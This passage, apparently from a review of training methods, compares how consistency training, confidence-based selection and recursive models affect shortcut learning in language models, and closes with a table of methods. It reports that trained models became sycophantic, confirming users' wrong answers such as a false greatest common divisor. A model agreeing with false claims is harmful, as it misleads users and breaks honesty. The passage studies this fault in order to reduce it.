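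The clearest harm involved a fault that Africa and Mani classify as sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. They trained models on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). As with other shortcuts, the models had a cue, here the proposed answer, that perfectly predicted the training response, and following it produces false statements when the user is wrong. Consistency training reduced this fault in only 25% of 174 runs. ACT increased it by 18.8 points, which was significant, and BCT increased it by 10.0 points, which was not.

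Consistency training can entrench an error if the answer it copies is already wrong. Earlier researchers used ACT and BCT to reduce sycophancy in models that usually answered the clean prompts well, but Africa and Mani started with models whose clean answers often contained the fault. There may not be a clean prompt at all. In both the restaurant reviews and the invented training set, the absence of the cue also predicts an answer, so deleting the cue replaces one misleading signal with another.

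Selecting the model's most confident response can also make a fault worse. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses does this if higher-scoring responses show more of the fault. Suppose a model gives the answer suggested by a cue 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and is always more confident when it follows the cue. The most confident of three responses will then follow the cue with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, and the model will train on that response. Selection by confidence reduced sycophancy in only 15% of 27 runs, whereas training on single, unselected responses left it almost unchanged. For most of the faults, though, scores were only weakly related to misbehaviour, so selection can't explain most of the changes they saw.

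Ordinary post-training gave some protection. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

### Hiding the cue

A model can't use a cue that is missing from its context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of working through a problem. A chain-of-thought model writes every step into one text and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. To calculate (2 × 2)² + 1, it would solve 2 × 2 in one context and 4² in another, and neither would contain the rest of the calculation.

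Researchers trained small six-layer recursive and chain-of-thought models on arithmetic expressions and planted six shortcuts, one at a time. In one case, a value returned early in the calculation always equalled the final answer. In another, the answer could be predicted from whether it fell at an odd or even position in the text. The shortcut was always visible in the full text, but not in the recursive model's current context. Both kinds of model scored at least 90% while the shortcut held. When it no longer held, the recursive models still scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, while the chain-of-thought models scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and their answers matched the shortcut in 70% to 99% of cases.

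Yang and colleagues explain this by description length, as Kasetty and colleagues did for simple features. A chain-of-thought model can represent the recursive rule, and with enough examples it did about as well when the test data resembled the training data. But if some rule that uses the full text is shorter than every rule that uses only the relevant part, a learner biased toward short rules will choose the full-text rule. They prove that such a rule must change its answer on at least one familiar subproblem when the surrounding text changes.

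The developer doesn't need to know the cue, but does need to know what each step requires, which is easy in arithmetic and much harder in conversation. Hiding the surrounding text also doesn't remove a cue within the subproblem, such as the wording of a short question. A developer could have a model restate "Is it true that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand?" as a plain claim and check it in a new context, but the experiments don't test this, and they measure accuracy rather than fabrication.

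### What each method requires

The table compares the methods by what a developer must know beforehand, what their trials measured and what they cost.

| Method | Knowledge required | Outcome measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The cue, and the group of every example | Accuracy on the worst group | Labelling; fails if a group is empty |
| Self-distillation | No cue; a suitable earlier copy of the model | Hallucination: errors on facts known before | Running a second model during training |
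| Attention-only training | No cue | Hallucination: errors on facts known before | Learns almost no new facts |
| GRASP | No cue, but its assumptions must hold | Misaligned answers and political slant | Training twice; may block wanted changes |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait | How often the trait appears | Inconsistent on ordinary data |
| Steering with persona vectors | Examples with and without the trait | How often the trait appears; refusals | Can make the model less sensitive to the vector |
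| Reward shaping | A score for the unwanted concept | Style and refusals | Suppresses related behaviour; can lower accuracy |
| Consistency training (ACT and BCT) | Pairs of prompts with and without the cue | Use of the shortcut; agreement with false answers | Can strengthen the fault |
| Recursive models | What information each step needs | Accuracy | Dividing the training data into subproblems |
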